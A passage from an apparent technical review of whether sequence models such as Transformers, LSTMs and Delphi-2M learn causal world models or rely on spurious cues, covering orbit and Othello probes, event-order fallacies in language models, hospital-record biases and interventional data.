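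For the network that tracks the last move, sequences that end at the same position get matching predictions in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle two, so R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs of sequences end at different positions. The predictions match for all four pairs in the top and bottom rows and for two pairs in each middle row. The average is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25. The network that tracks the legal moves doesn't distinguish positions 2 and 3, because at both the walker can step either way or stay. The probe needs both scores because this network has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

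The ideal network has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels make different states look alike half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores they report so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### The orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. They divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The model was far more accurate than a baseline that repeats the last position. One step ahead, its mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the baseline. A hundred steps ahead, the model's error was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the baseline's was 4.0 × 10⁻².

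An orbit's state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These quantities are continuous, so the probe measures how close two predictions are instead of whether they match. It compares the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The Transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

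They also tested the network on force by fine-tuning it to predict the force vector on each planet of our solar system, with 1% of the true vectors as examples. Its predictions for the other points were poor, but an oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states did well.

On a larger set of simulated systems, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe its predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and r is the distance. They ran the search on five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas, including

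$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The search found Newton's law every time for the oracle. The odd formulas probably aren't laws the network learned, because symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well. But they are good evidence that no single simple law describes the network's predictions.

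The comparison with the oracle isn't quite fair, because the oracle receives the masses while the Transformer receives only positions, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its path. To reduce this disadvantage, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled points from every test orbit, leaving only the distance to vary. In the solar-system test they also scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the predictions were still poor. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help either, and the formula in that case was $m_1/e^{r}$.

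The researchers ran a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received an orbit of 450 points with the force given at ten of them, but was not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor.

This is consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues from the previous section, which requires every combination of past values to be possible. Noiseless orbits are far from meeting that requirement, because two positions of a planet and the mass of its sun determine all its other positions. Many functions of the past therefore give the same perfect forecast, and the training data can't be used to tell which one matches the physics. Hospital records and machine logs are noisier, which brings them closer to meeting the requirement, but they too contain events that nearly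 always occur together.

### Walks and board games

The other two tasks resemble event sequences more closely, because their data are lists of discrete moves. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including an LSTM and a Transformer, to predict the next move in random walks and in Othello games. Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time for the walks and at least 99.2% of the time for Othello. The probe scores were much less impressive:

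| Network | Walk, R-IB | Walk, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on next moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on next moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

On the walks, the LSTM scored best of the five trained networks and the Transformer scored worst. This may be because an LSTM updates its state at every step, while a Transformer can compute the position by a shortcut. Scores fell as the number of positions on the line grew to five.

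Learning to predict Othello moves did not improve the Transformer's scores on this test. Its R-IB stayed the same, and its D-IB was well below that of an untrained network. These scores cover only a small part of the game, because Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another. They did this to prevent a network from scoring well just by recognising reordered moves.

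Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks track the set of legal next moves rather than the board, since that set is all a network needs to predict a legal move. Two different boards can allow the same moves. If the hypothesis is right, the network should confuse such boards more often than boards that allow different moves. For the Othello Transformer, D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. For the LSTM, the figures were 0.519 and 0.610. The gap was in the same direction for all five networks, in both Othello and the walks.

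In another experiment, they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board. It often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one.

The networks must track more than the legal moves, since a network that tracked nothing else would have a D-IB of zero on boards with the same legal moves. It's also unclear why the networks lean toward tracking legal moves. A Transformer doesn't need to keep an exact record of the board, because it can reread the whole game before the next move. That explanation doesn't apply to a plain recurrent network, which can't reread the game and had the widest gap in Othello, 0.521 against 0.798.

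A network trained on hospital records could make a similar mistake. If doctors order the same tests for two illnesses, training the network to predict the next entry does little to make it distinguish the illnesses at that point, even if a certain drug helps patients with one and harms patients with the other.

There is also evidence that the trained networks had stored a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on three new tasks that depend on it, such as stating after each move which colour has more pieces. The Transformer got 95.6% right on that task, against 75.4% for one without earlier training, and the LSTM got 90.1% against 78.6%. Other researchers have read the board from the hidden states of Othello networks and changed the predicted moves by altering the board encoded there. Low probe scores therefore imply only that the board doesn't control how the network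 generalises from a hundred examples, and the network may still represent it. This matters because Samel and colleagues expected a faithful representation to make it easier to adapt to small data sets, among other benefits.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) find a similar gap in networks that control simulated machines. These networks encode what they observe in a hidden state and predict how that state will change after each action. The paper calls such a network faithful if the hidden state it predicts after an action matches its encoding of the real outcome, and if it encodes different real states differently.

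Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three leading systems on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when their predicted states went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned from reward, so that it planned with its predicted states alone. On the pendulum and cart tasks, its reward dropped sharply when it worked from images. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and accurate prediction were uncorrelated across tasks (−0.11). These results fit the sceptical view well, but the systems train partly on reward, which encourages accurate prediction less than training on forecasting does.

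### From Kepler to Newton

Vafa and colleagues showed that one Transformer, trained in one way, hadn't learned Newton's mechanics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why and got a different result by changing three things.

Liu and colleagues started with the 7,000 bins. Each bin begins as its own random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The network that Vafa and colleagues had released had only partly learned this. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its bin's vector had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute the force without an accurate distance. That is plausible, but the network's forecasts were so precise that it must have had accurate positions in some more complicated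 form.

Using fewer bins helps. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map grows with the number of bins V and shrinks with the amount of data D:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, a map with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to be equally good. Their first change was to drop the bins. The network takes in and outputs raw coordinates, which turns the task from classification into regression.

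Vafa and colleagues had tried regression too and found that it worked worse. The reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that small errors build up when a network forecasts from its own earlier forecasts. Their simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learns to correct errors:

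$$L = \sum_i \left\lVert \mathbf r_{i+1} - f(\mathbf r_i + \sigma \boldsymbol\epsilon_i, \ldots, \mathbf r_0 + \sigma \boldsymbol\epsilon_0) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step i, f is the network, $\boldsymbol\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. With a moderate amount of noise, regression beat classification at every data set size tested.

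The resulting network had still learned something like Kepler's model rather than Newton's. When Liu and colleagues trained linear decoders on its hidden states, they could recover the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well.

The third change was to shorten the attention window from 100 positions to two. Newton's law needs only two past positions when the time step $\Delta t$ is short, as a standard approximation shows:

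$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\mathbf r_t}{\lVert \mathbf r_t \rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun, with G the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. The shorter window reversed the pattern:

| Positions in the window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
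|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

These measurements refute the idea that Transformers inherently cannot learn the physics. They also expose a weakness in tests like the inductive bias probe, because a network can fail the test for one structure while tracking another real one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a structure that someone has proposed. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu, the reply's lead author, points out that people predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. He concludes that several world models can be equally good when the only task is to predict one kind of motion.

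But in their reply, Liu and colleagues also concede a lot to the sceptics. The long-window network made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. With a long window, training led to the model that predicted better, and the force law appeared only after the researchers shortened the window. They write that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

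The difference matters for causal questions. Suppose something pushes a planet onto a new orbit. Newton's law still holds, and a network that applies it to the last two positions will predict correctly again once both positions come after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models will do much better in unfamiliar conditions.

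The new experiments were also easier than the original ones, because they kept the sun's position and mass fixed and used one time interval instead of two. Linear decoders measure what a network's hidden states contain, while the inductive bias probe measures how the network generalises, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, give a reason to keep these apart. They kept the 7,000 bins and the next-token training, and added targets such as the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The angular momentum target improved the network's forecasts. In general, though, a more accurate readout of a physical quantity didn't automatically lead to better long-range forecasts, so a network can represent the right quantity without using it well. The improvement from the angular momentum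 target also suggests that regression isn't the only remedy. *From Kepler to Newton* says in its abstract that without suitable built-in assumptions the law "is impossible to learn", but a limited set of failed configurations can't prove that.

The third change would be hard to copy for event sequences. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew Newton's law. In a hospital, a drug may act within minutes and an infection only after days, so a short window could cut off real causes. Their other suggestion, training on more varied tasks, is more promising because fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic systems, whereas Newton's laws cover both.

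### Event order in language models

Language models are useful here because one misleading pattern is easy to identify. If writers tend to mention causes before effects, the order of mention will predict which event is the cause, even though that order is only a feature of the writing.

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 models on sentences about the order of fictional events, such as "event1 preceded event2". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to the first event causing the second, the second causing the first, and neither causing the other.

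After training on sentences that always named the earlier event first, the smallest model chose "event1 causes event2" in 92.6% of cases, but only in 1.9% when the same option was worded "event2 is caused by event1". When the training sentences always named the later event first, the figures were 0% and 100%. The model had learned which name comes first, regardless of what the sentences meant. Larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, did the same.

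Using the opposite order of names in just 10% of the training sentences greatly weakened this position heuristic. But when the order was fully mixed, the models made a different error, the post hoc fallacy of inferring that earlier events cause later ones. They did so more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and larger models did it more.

The models could usually rule out a later event as the cause of an earlier one. The smallest did so in 76.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. And when Joshi and colleagues added sentences stating which events did and didn't cause each other, the model stopped inferring causation from order, even for pairs that those sentences didn't cover. So the fallacy came from the contents of the training data, as the sceptical view predicts, rather than from a fixed limit on what the model could learn.

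In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested language models on short stories that state their causal links outright. Some stories present events in causal order and others in reverse. A reversed story might first explain that a wine tasting made a charity fundraiser possible, and then that an art exhibition had led to the wine tasting. Human readers recovered the right chain in over 98% of a sample of stories. When asked directly whether one event caused another, GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories but much worse on the backward ones, especially long ones. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help much.

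The model did better when Yamin and colleagues asked it to write out the story's whole causal graph and then looked up the answer in the graph themselves. Backward stories were then no harder than forward ones. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model its graph along with a backward story and asked the direct question.

They found the same pattern when a story conflicted with the causal relations the model had learned in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for stories assembled from real sentences.

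| Method | Story fits the model's prior knowledge | Story conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.9 | 52.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 89.2 | 57.6 |
| Answer looked up in the model's graph | 97.9 | 93.2 |

The model could therefore infer the causal structure of the text, but often didn't use it when answering a direct question. As with Math's readouts, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model failed to infer the structure.

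GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results for newer models are mixed. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested five models, most of them small and recent, on the order of events in 360 stories. The task did not test causation. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correctly ordered 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before". The models did worst on flashbacks, where the story tells the later event first. The prompt usually listed the events in the same order as the story, so either the list or the story could have misled the models.

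*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It tested cases where two causes can produce the same effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. Someone who sees the wet lawn and learns that it rained should think the sprinkler less likely. Most of the models made this adjustment strongly, while people made it only weakly. But Llama 2 went wrong on a different task, which was inferring a causal structure from the order of events rather than applying one.

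## The view that recorded events cannot decide the matter

The sceptics' experiments tested particular networks on particular data, but a third view applies to any learner. It holds that the best way to predict depends on what the records include and how accurate they are, so even a perfect learner may be right to rely on an event that causes nothing. Two causal structures can also produce exactly the same records, in which case no learner can tell them apart.

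A hypothetical machine fills a tank. Event A is a valve opening, event B is a pump starting, and the outcome Y is a full tank. Y follows with probability 0.9 if A precedes B and 0.1 if B precedes A, and both orders are equally likely. The log also includes a cue C, the colour of a status lamp. In 95% of runs, the lamp is green if A came first and red if B did. The lamp has no effect on the tank.

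### When the records are clean

A predictor that follows the order guesses "full" whenever A came first and "empty" otherwise. It is right in 90% of runs. A predictor that follows the lamp guesses "full" on green and "empty" on red. It is right if the lamp shows the true order and the tank behaves as usual, or if the lamp is wrong and the tank happens to do the unusual thing as well:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

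When A comes first, the tank fills in 90% of runs whether the lamp is green or red. The lamp therefore adds nothing for a predictor that already has the order, so the best predictor does not use it, as the hopeful view implies.

A learner can discover this only from the 5% of runs in which the lamp and the order disagree, about 50 in a log of 1,000. If the lamp always agreed with the order, both predictors would score 0.90 and no observation could tell them apart. A network could then use the order, the lamp or a mixture and get the same training score.

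### When the recorded order is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the clocks on the valve and the pump drift, so that the log gives the wrong order in 10% of runs, independently of the lamp. The lamp still agrees with the true order in 95% of runs. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 runs.

| Which indicators show the true order | Runs | Runs where following the log is right | Runs where following the lamp is right |
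|---|---|---|---|
| Log and lamp | 8,550 | 7,695 | 7,695 |
| Log only | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Lamp only | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Neither | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 8,200 | 8,600 |

The log now scores 0.82 and the lamp still scores 0.86, so the best predictor follows the lamp. In general, an indicator that gets the order wrong with probability e has an accuracy of

$$0.9(1-e) + 0.1e = 0.9 - 0.8e.$$

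The lamp is therefore the better guide as soon as the log is wrong in more than 5% of runs.

The log still helps predict what the tank does. When the log and lamp agree, the tank does what they indicate in 90% of runs. When they disagree, it does what the lamp indicates in 64%. A network that outputs probabilities should therefore use both, but its best yes-or-no guess always matches the lamp. If someone sets the lamp by tossing a coin, the accuracy of that guess drops to 50%, while following the log would still give 82%.

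A network that relies on the lamp may still have learned the causal structure, because the lamp is good evidence of the true order, which is the cause. One network might use the log and the lamp to estimate the probability that A came first, and use that to calculate how likely the tank is to fill. Another might calculate how likely the tank is to fill directly from the log and the lamp, without representing the true order. Both would give the same output for every record, although only the first tracks the mechanism. Relying on a cue is therefore weak evidence about what a network represents.

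*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives a similar result for linear models with one causal and one non-causal feature. Noise in the non-causal feature does no harm if the cause is measured perfectly. If the cause is measured with noise, the fitted model relies partly on the non-causal feature. As that noise grows without limit, the weight on the cause falls to zero and the weight on the non-causal feature settles at a nonzero value.

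The paper also argues that imperfect features learned by a deep network act like measurement noise, even when the original data contain no errors. If that is right, error-free records aren't enough to stop a network from relying on cues. In the baseball clips, a network that can't reliably detect whether the bat touched the ball would benefit from using the umpire as a cue.

### What the best predictor needs

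The tank is one case of a general fact about prediction. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard result about an outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that contains all the available information about that outcome. The boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group helps to interpret the effects. For example, an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire if someone was testing the alarm.

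The result assumes that the causal graph covers all the relevant variables and that each member of the boundary changes the average outcome. It then follows that every set of variables that allows the best possible prediction must include the whole boundary. For a network that tags complete clips, the boundary includes after-effects such as the umpire's signal. For a network that forecasts the next event, the boundary contains only causes if the records include everything relevant, which is why the hopeful view works best for forecasting. Where there are hidden variables, even Wang and colleagues suggest treating the graph from their Transformer as a Markov blanket, a set that contains the predictive information, rather than as a finished causal graph.

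Wan and colleagues also calculate how much error two kinds of mistake add in a linear model. Including an unnecessary variable adds about $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and n is the number of examples, so this error shrinks toward zero as the data grow. Leaving out a member of the boundary adds an error that no amount of data removes. Training on a large data set therefore favors keeping an informative non-cause but does little to favor dropping a useless variable.

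When data is limited, unnecessary variables can still substantially increase prediction error. Wan and colleagues simulated 3,450 prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 candidate variables and 1,000 examples each. Restricting a small neural network to the true boundary cut its median error by 24%. The reduction was only 2% for LASSO, a linear method that discards most variables on its own. These experiments used tables rather than sequences, but the reasoning about missing information applies to both.

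### When a common cause is hidden

So far the log has contained the real cause, even if with errors. Suppose now that the valve and the pump don't matter, and that everything depends on the supply voltage H, which nobody records. The voltage is high or low with equal probability, like a fair coin. The lamp matches it in 90% of runs (green for high, red for low), and so does the tank (full for high, empty for low), independently of the lamp. The lamp then predicts the tank correctly if both match the voltage or neither does:

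$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If an engineer sets the lamp by hand, it no longer carries any information about the voltage, and its accuracy falls to 0.50.

Compare this with another machine, in which the lamp's circuit also controls the tank. The lamp is green in half the runs, and the tank does what the lamp indicates in 82% of them. The two machines produce the same log:

| Lamp and tank | Share of runs, hidden voltage | Share of runs, lamp controls the tank |
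|---|---|---|
| Green, full | 41% | 41% |
| Green, empty | 9% | 9% |
| Red, full | 9% | 9% |
| Red, empty | 41% | 41% |
| **Chance of a full tank if someone sets the lamp to green** | 50% | 82% |

More runs would give more precise estimates of the four shares, and a larger network would fit them more closely, but neither would help predict what happens when the engineer switches the lamp by hand. The order of events doesn't help either, because the lamp comes on before the tank fills in both machines.

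Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, proved that this is normally the case, not only with tanks. They work with structural causal models, which specify how each variable depends on its causes and on outside influences. They first construct a family of neural networks that can represent any such model with finitely many possible values, including its answers about interventions and counterfactuals. They then show that even with these networks, fitting the observations perfectly doesn't guarantee the right answers about interventions. For almost every true model, the family also includes a network that produces the same observations but differs on what interventions would do. "Almost every" means here that the exceptions have measure zero, like single points on a line.

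This doesn't contradict the theorem of Wang and colleagues, who assume that no hidden factor ties a past event to a later one in this way. Xia and colleagues also need outside assumptions. Their method starts with a causal diagram, which must come from a source other than the observations. The diagram states which variables may affect which and where hidden common causes may exist. The method then determines whether the observations are enough to calculate a given effect and, if they are, trains a network to estimate it.

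Recording the voltage would solve the problem, just as recording the infection does for the fever and the rash. But nobody can tell from the four shares in the log that anything is missing, so someone has to know enough about the machine to measure its voltage.

Dropping every variable that isn't a known cause is a poor remedy, because it can make predictions worse even when conditions change. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) examines an outcome with two causes, only one of them recorded, and a proxy for the unrecorded cause. In its simulations, using the proxy reduced the error as long as the proxy remained reliable, and a shift in the average of the unrecorded cause could only make the proxy more useful. Once the proxy became noisy enough, a model that used only the recorded cause did better. Whether to use such a variable therefore depends on what will change, which the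 training records may not show.

### Why doctors order tests at 4 am

In a hospital, a doctor's decision to order a test can act as the lamp. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much such decisions reveal. They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each kind, they predicted whether the patient would still be alive about three years later, using either the results or only the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). All the models also included age, sex and race.

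For 174 kinds of test, results or timing improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these, the timing predicted survival better than the results did. The presence of a test in the record was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds. Most of these were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower one, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

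For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors at these hospitals mostly saw only sick patients in the middle of the night, so ordering the test at that hour was itself a bad sign. Survival differed even more with the time since the previous count. Only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after another count, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

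The hour of the test doesn't harm the patient, and as Agniel and colleagues remark, no clinician would delay a test to improve someone's chances. The severity of the illness is a hidden common cause of the early test and the later death. The test result measures that severity imperfectly, so the timing can improve a model's predictions even when the model already has the result. The hospital case therefore has both the hidden voltage problem and the faulty log problem.

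The models were deliberately simple, and each covered one kind of test. With a full medical history, the timing might add less to the prediction. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, because certain laboratory values vary over the day. The finding is still strong evidence that a sequence model trained on time-stamped hospital records has access to cues that are powerful for prediction but would be useless as treatments.

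Hospital records can also list events in the wrong order. A diabetes code is dated to the diagnosis, but the disease may have begun years earlier. A complication of diabetes can therefore appear in the record before the diabetes that caused it. Correcting typing errors wouldn't help, because the date of diagnosis is recorded correctly.

Illness also affects how much there is to record. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore tend to select the sick ones.

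Such patterns have misled researchers as well as networks. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily cycle in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a current system with a similar problem. The system uses a Transformer to fill in missing laboratory values before predicting diagnoses, but the paper acknowledges that some information about which tests doctors ordered still reaches the prediction model.

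### What Delphi-2M learned from its records

Delphi-2M, the disease-history Transformer, learned many patterns of this kind besides the one for septicaemia. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Shmatko and colleagues found that the predicted rate is on average ten times as high in people who have other hospital records as in people who don't.

The way UK Biobank recruited its participants created another false pattern. Most were between 40 and 70 when they joined, and all had to be alive to join. The data therefore contain no deaths before recruitment, and the death rate jumps from zero when people enter the study. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model may attribute this jump to unrelated facts recorded at the same time, such as body mass index, which the Biobank measured at recruitment.

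Other patterns probably come from biology but still don't identify causes. Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the past events, to explain the forecast for one participant with pancreatic cancer. A series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted risk of this cancer 19-fold shortly before doctors found it. Some of those diagnoses may have been early signs of an undetected tumour. The tumour would then have caused both the digestive problems and the later cancer diagnosis, and treating the digestive problems wouldn't have prevented the cancer.

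The SHAP values were also often symmetrical, meaning that two diseases raised each other's predicted rates by about the same amount. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the model placing diseases that occur close together in time near one another in its representation. Symmetry is easier to explain if two diseases share a cause than if one simply causes the other.

These problems don't make Delphi-2M a bad forecaster. Without retraining, it predicted diseases in Danish registers almost as well as in later UK Biobank data, with an average AUC of 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in Britain (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Much of what it learned therefore applies beyond one database. But success in both countries doesn't rule out a hidden common cause that operates in both, such as undiagnosed tumours that cause digestive problems.

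### Whether interventions would settle it

The natural reply is to collect data from interventions, which works very well in the hidden-voltage case. If an engineer sets the lamp to green 100 times, the tank will fill about 50 times if the voltage causes it to fill and about 82 times if the lamp does.

Training a network on such data is less simple, since a few interventions can disappear among ordinary runs. Take the machine whose log gives the wrong order in 10% of runs, and suppose that someone sets the lamp at random in a share q of runs without marking them in the log. Following the lamp then has an accuracy of

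$$0.86(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.86 - 0.36q.$$

This stays above the 0.82 for following the log until q exceeds one ninth. If the engineer sets the lamp in 5% of runs, the best predictor still follows it. But if the log marks those runs, a network can learn to use the lamp in ordinary runs and ignore it in the marked ones.

It also matters which event the engineer sets. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* argues that a model trained on data in which someone has set the causal feature will rely on that feature alone, even with noisy measurements. That holds if the intervention breaks the link between cause and cue. If the lamp is wired to the valve and the pump, setting their order by hand will also change the lamp, so the lamp will remain as useful a cue as before. To break the link, the engineer would have to set the lamp itself.

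Hospitals run randomised trials of drugs, but they can't randomise most of the events in their records. Delphi-2M covers 1,256 diagnoses, and nobody can assign diseases to people to find out what follows.

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether interventional data would teach small language models the direction of an effect. The training data came from simulated worlds with a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once one accounts for another factor. In the test worlds, a hidden factor pushed X up and Y down, so high X went with low Y, even though setting X higher by hand raised Y.

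The models worked with lines of numbers rather than ordinary sentences. A prompt usually contained a few records from one world, followed by a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Xun asked this for five values of X and fitted a straight line to the answers. A rising line counted as the right direction, a falling line as the reverse, and a nearly flat line as neither.

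In the first experiment, the records in the prompt were ordinary observations, and Xun varied the share of training examples that came from interventions. More interventional examples didn't improve the direction. Models trained with no interventional examples got it right in half of the worlds, partly by luck, and models trained only on interventional examples got it right in 40%. The average slope grew in magnitude from 0.169 to 0.384, but the lines still pointed the wrong way. The result is less damning because the common cause was hidden. The observations in the prompt therefore didn't determine the direction, and a model could only fall back on what was typical in training. Xun notes that following the correlation was a reasonable shortcut, because it gave the right direction for most pairs of variables.

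The main experiment changed the records in the prompt. Xun trained separate models on prompts with observations, interventions or both, always with interventional questions, and tested them on the same 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

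Because the records are noisy, even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. The four reversals in the last row are therefore about what we would expect by chance. The middle row is the most informative because its prompts contained direct evidence of the effect.

Xun then tested the model trained on mixed prompts, without retraining it, after removing the observations from the prompts. It now got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observations gave no such improvement. In a further test on 37 worlds, the model was right in 31 when the prompt included one observation and in 17 when it included four. Replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros, while keeping the prompt's layout, restored most of the right answers. The model could therefore use interventional evidence, but the content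 of misleading observations in the same prompt often overrode it.

These models were small, with about 26 million parameters. At 930 million parameters, the model trained with mixed prompts still reversed the direction in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the model trained with interventions only. But the interventions-only model gave nearly flat lines in 33 worlds, so the larger models had learned the effects poorly, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

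More seriously, X had a positive effect on Y in every training world, so a model could often get the direction right by assuming that effects are positive. Xun tested the models on 27 textbook-style worlds with negative effects, and they gave the wrong direction in at least 24. Retraining with positive and negative effects in random proportion helped the model prompted with interventions only, and its slopes reached 74% of their true size on worlds like those in training. The model with mixed prompts learned almost nothing about the effects. On the textbook-style worlds, both retrained models were as biased towards positive answers as before.

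## What performance on changed data shows

Researchers often test what a network has learned by giving it data that differ from its training data. What changed in the data determines whether a collapse in accuracy means the network relied on a spurious regularity, and whether steady accuracy means it learned the real mechanism. A network can fail on new data even when it uses only the true causes, as a very simple task demonstrates.

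### Two ways to keep track of a switch

Suppose a pump has one button, which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. A log records each second whether someone pressed the button (1) or not (0), and a network has to work out from the log whether the pump is running. If the pump is off at the start, it is running whenever the number of presses so far is odd, so computer scientists call this task parity.

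The pump is a finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after step t (on or off), $\sigma_t$ is the input at that step, and $\delta$ is the rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how networks imitate such systems.

A recurrent network can apply the rule directly by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. For the log 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored state is on, on, off and then on. The network repeats the same step for each entry, so this method works for any log length and any number of presses.

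A Transformer with a few layers can count the presses, though it can't take a separate step for each of 100 events. If attention weighs all the events equally, its output is the average of the 0s and 1s. The log above has four events and an average of 0.75, so it contains three presses. The second part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then only has to give the right answer for three, an odd number. Liu, Ash and colleagues call this a shortcut because a few parallel operations replace one step per event. They proved that a Transformer can imitate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, and that for many automata a fixed number is enough.

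Both methods use only the button presses, which are the only causes. But the counting method also requires knowing which counts are odd, and a network learns this from the counts in its training data. The training sequences had 100 steps, with 0 and 1 equally likely at each. About 96% of these sequences contain between 40 and 60 ones, and a sequence with 90 practically never occurs, so a network can fit the training data without classifying 90 correctly.

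The experiments fit this explanation. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 Transformers got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. On parity, the Transformers' accuracy fell when the researchers made 1s more or less common than in training, and it was poor on unfamiliar counts of 1s, while an LSTM stayed perfect.

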